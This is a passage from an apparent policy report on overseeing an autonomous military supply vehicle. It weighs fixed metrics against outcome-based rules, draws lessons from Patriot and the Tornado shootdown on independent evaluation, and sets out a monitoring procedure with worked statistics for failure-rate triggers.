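Section 3.6 of the Department of Defense guidebook advises that policy specify outcomes, decisions and processes rather than specific metrics, because technological change soon makes a fixed number outdated. It cites Goodhart's law and CNA's report, and warns that a clear numerical limit encourages developers to aim for it or avoid it. For example, if a safety rule covered autonomous vehicles over 500 kilograms, a maker could build one that weighed 499 kilograms to avoid the rule.

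The guidebook offers Directive 3000.09 as a better model. Under the directive, whether a weapon needs senior review depends on whether it selects and engages targets, and there is no numerical limit. The 2023 update made only minor changes, despite great advances in AI. This is good evidence that the text lasts, but it doesn't show that the directive works, because a rule can also last when it is too vague for anyone to break.

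Without a threshold, it is hard to hold anybody to a standard. For example, decision makers could say they had met the standard of "positive human control" whatever happened at the console. The guidebook says that requirements for autonomous systems are often subjective, untestable or poorly defined. ClearanceJobs defends metrics more generally, arguing that organizations need them to judge their progress and that they aren't necessarily flawed.

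The two sides disagree partly because they are talking about different documents. A department-wide policy covers thousands of uses and may stay in force for a decade, so a single required arrival rate would be too strict for some vehicles and too lax for others. A trust specification covers one use for perhaps a month, so the brigade can require 90% confidence that at least 80% of night runs arrive, and revise the figure when the roads or the alternatives change. Policy could require every program to set such a threshold before testing, give reasons for it and state when it expires. Officials could then check compliance without giving developers one permanent number to design vehicles around.

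People still have an incentive to game the local threshold under this compromise, but gaming is less rewarding because the threshold doesn't last long. It is also easier to detect if the people who set the threshold don't collect the data.

### Who should do the measuring

CNA recommends using data that the organization being measured did not produce. A program office usually has to answer for its schedule and budget, as Hawley points out, so it has a reason to treat a bad result as an isolated problem. Its engineers can do this without lying, by deciding that the operator was at fault whenever the cause of a failed run is in doubt.

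Independent evaluation helps only if someone acts on the findings. Hawley's 2007 report reviews 20 years of work on Patriot under MANPRINT, the Army's program for matching equipment to the people who use it. Test results showed signs of the human problems well before 2003, but the program's specialists didn't raise the alarm. Others dismissed the problems as training issues to fix later, and mostly never fixed them. After the 2006 test, the Army's evaluation centre concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the training standard provided. The people who requested the software's release still largely ignored this conclusion.

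An evaluator therefore needs direct access to the raw logs, the right to report to someone above the program manager, and a rule that the program must answer each finding before the system goes into use. Without that rule, a program can accept an independent report and change nothing.

The inquiries into the downing of the Tornado show how the choice of investigator can affect an explanation. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, attributes the misidentification to an equipment failure on the British aircraft and says that the American crew followed existing rules. The British inquiry agreed on both points but also listed the rules and the crew's training among the causes. However, an American board was at least as harsh about training, saying that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

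Independent testers have weaknesses too, because they know the system less well than its engineers and depend on the program for vehicles, software and explanations. A brigade can't afford a test agency for one supply vehicle, but it can trade reviewers with other units. Two brigades that review each other might become lenient, so it would be safer for three or more to rotate, with no brigade reviewing the one that reviews it.

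### A monitoring procedure

The supply vehicle's brigade could monitor its proxies as follows, using several of CNA's recommendations:

1. Give the data to independent reviewers. An engineer from another brigade decides which runs failed and which route changes were bad, using definitions that the brigade wrote down before the trial.
2. Keep some test scenarios secret. The maker and the operators know the standard but not the exact obstacles, as in a driving test. If the vehicle handles 38 of 40 published obstacles but only 28 of 40 similar secret ones, its makers have probably tuned it to the published list.
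3. Use several unlike proxies. An arrival count, an engineer's review of route changes and a complaint from the forward platoon are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.
4. Retest after any update or other important change. This includes new crews, a new jammer and a change in the operator's job, such as supervising three vehicles instead of one.
5. Compare test results with what happens in the field, and check whether the first still predict the second.
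6. Set triggers in advance. The commander writes down which results will start an investigation and which will suspend the vehicle.

CNA recommends collecting data either secretly or after the event, but operators who discover hidden observers may stop trusting the testers and the vehicle. The brigade can tell operators that reviewers may examine any run, without revealing which runs they will examine. It should never keep a known danger secret to preserve a test.

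Sources also disagree on how much to measure. CNA recommends measuring all the relevant characteristics of a system rather than a representative few, while Donmez and colleagues recommend the smallest set that answers the question. The brigade can record many measures automatically and have the reviewer examine a few chosen at random each month. The random choice keeps people from knowing which number to improve, and the reviewer doesn't have to analyse everything.

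A trust measure needs retesting when the operator's job changes, as it did with Patriot. Over 25 years, Patriot crews gradually went from controlling engagements to supervising a machine that did so. Hawley found that the later human-factors assessments were much the same as the early ones. Perhaps no single upgrade seemed large enough to justify a new approach, so a brigade should also schedule a full review at fixed intervals, such as once a year.

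Unlike proxies are most useful when they disagree. Suppose the brigade records these results over three months:

| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that arrive | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Interventions per hour of working link | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Bad route changes accepted | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Safety-monitor stops per 100 runs | 4 | 7 | 12 |

A commander who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the vehicle works as well as ever and that operators trust it more each month. The other two rows suggest that the operators have stopped checking. The safety monitor may be catching many of the resulting errors, which would explain why the arrival rate hasn't changed. A good reviewer would visit the operators now instead of waiting for an error that the monitor can't catch.

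The reviewer can compare the operators' simulator scores with their field results. In the acceptance test, the operators rejected 41 of 48 bad route changes, or 85%. Suppose they reject only 12 of the first 20 bad changes in the field. If their true rate were still 85%, they would do this badly less than 1% of the time. Either the simulator was too easy or the operators have become less careful, and the reviewer can find out which by retesting them in the simulator. If they score 85% again, the simulator predicts field performance poorly, but if they score 60%, their checking has got worse.

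### Choosing a trigger

A trigger should catch a real decline without being set off repeatedly by bad luck. Suppose the commander accepted the vehicle expecting 10% of its runs to fail. Over the next 40 field runs, he should expect about four failures. If the true rate is still 10% and the runs are independent, the chance of nine or more failures is only about 1.5%, so nine failures would be strong evidence that something has changed.

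The opposite mistake is more likely. If the failure rate has doubled to 20%, the vehicle will fail nine or more times in only 41% of such blocks, so this trigger would miss the decline more often than not. A lower trigger catches more declines but gives more false alarms:

| Trigger in 40 runs | False alarms if the rate is still 10% | Chance of catching a rise to 20% | Chance of catching a rise to 30% |
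|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more failures | 10% | 71% | 98% |
| 8 or more failures | 4% | 56% | 94% |
| 9 or more failures | 1.5% | 41% | 89% |

The commander can set two triggers for each monthly block of 40 runs. Seven failures would lead to an investigation, which takes an engineer a day or two, and nine would suspend night runs. Over a year, a vehicle that hasn't changed would have about a 17% chance of at least one false suspension and about a 72% chance of at least one needless investigation. The brigade should plan for these investigations, or its officers may start to ignore the alarm.

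Some events should count as triggers even if they happen only once. If the vehicle fails to stop for a person, that single failure should be enough, without waiting for a statistically significant number of injuries. Near misses, such as a safety-monitor stop within a metre of a soldier, should also count because they can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone.

When a trigger goes off, the reviewer can look for the cause by sorting the failures by date, software version, operator, terrain and enemy activity. If nine failures all followed a software update, the update may be the cause, which is less likely if they were spread evenly over the month. The reviewer should also check whether the definition of failure has changed, since someone applying a stricter standard can record more failures even when the vehicle performs the same.

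The commander should decide beforehand what would end a suspension, such as passing the acceptance test again under the new conditions. Otherwise, the vehicle may go back into use the first night the platoon runs short of ammunition, before anyone has found out why it failed.
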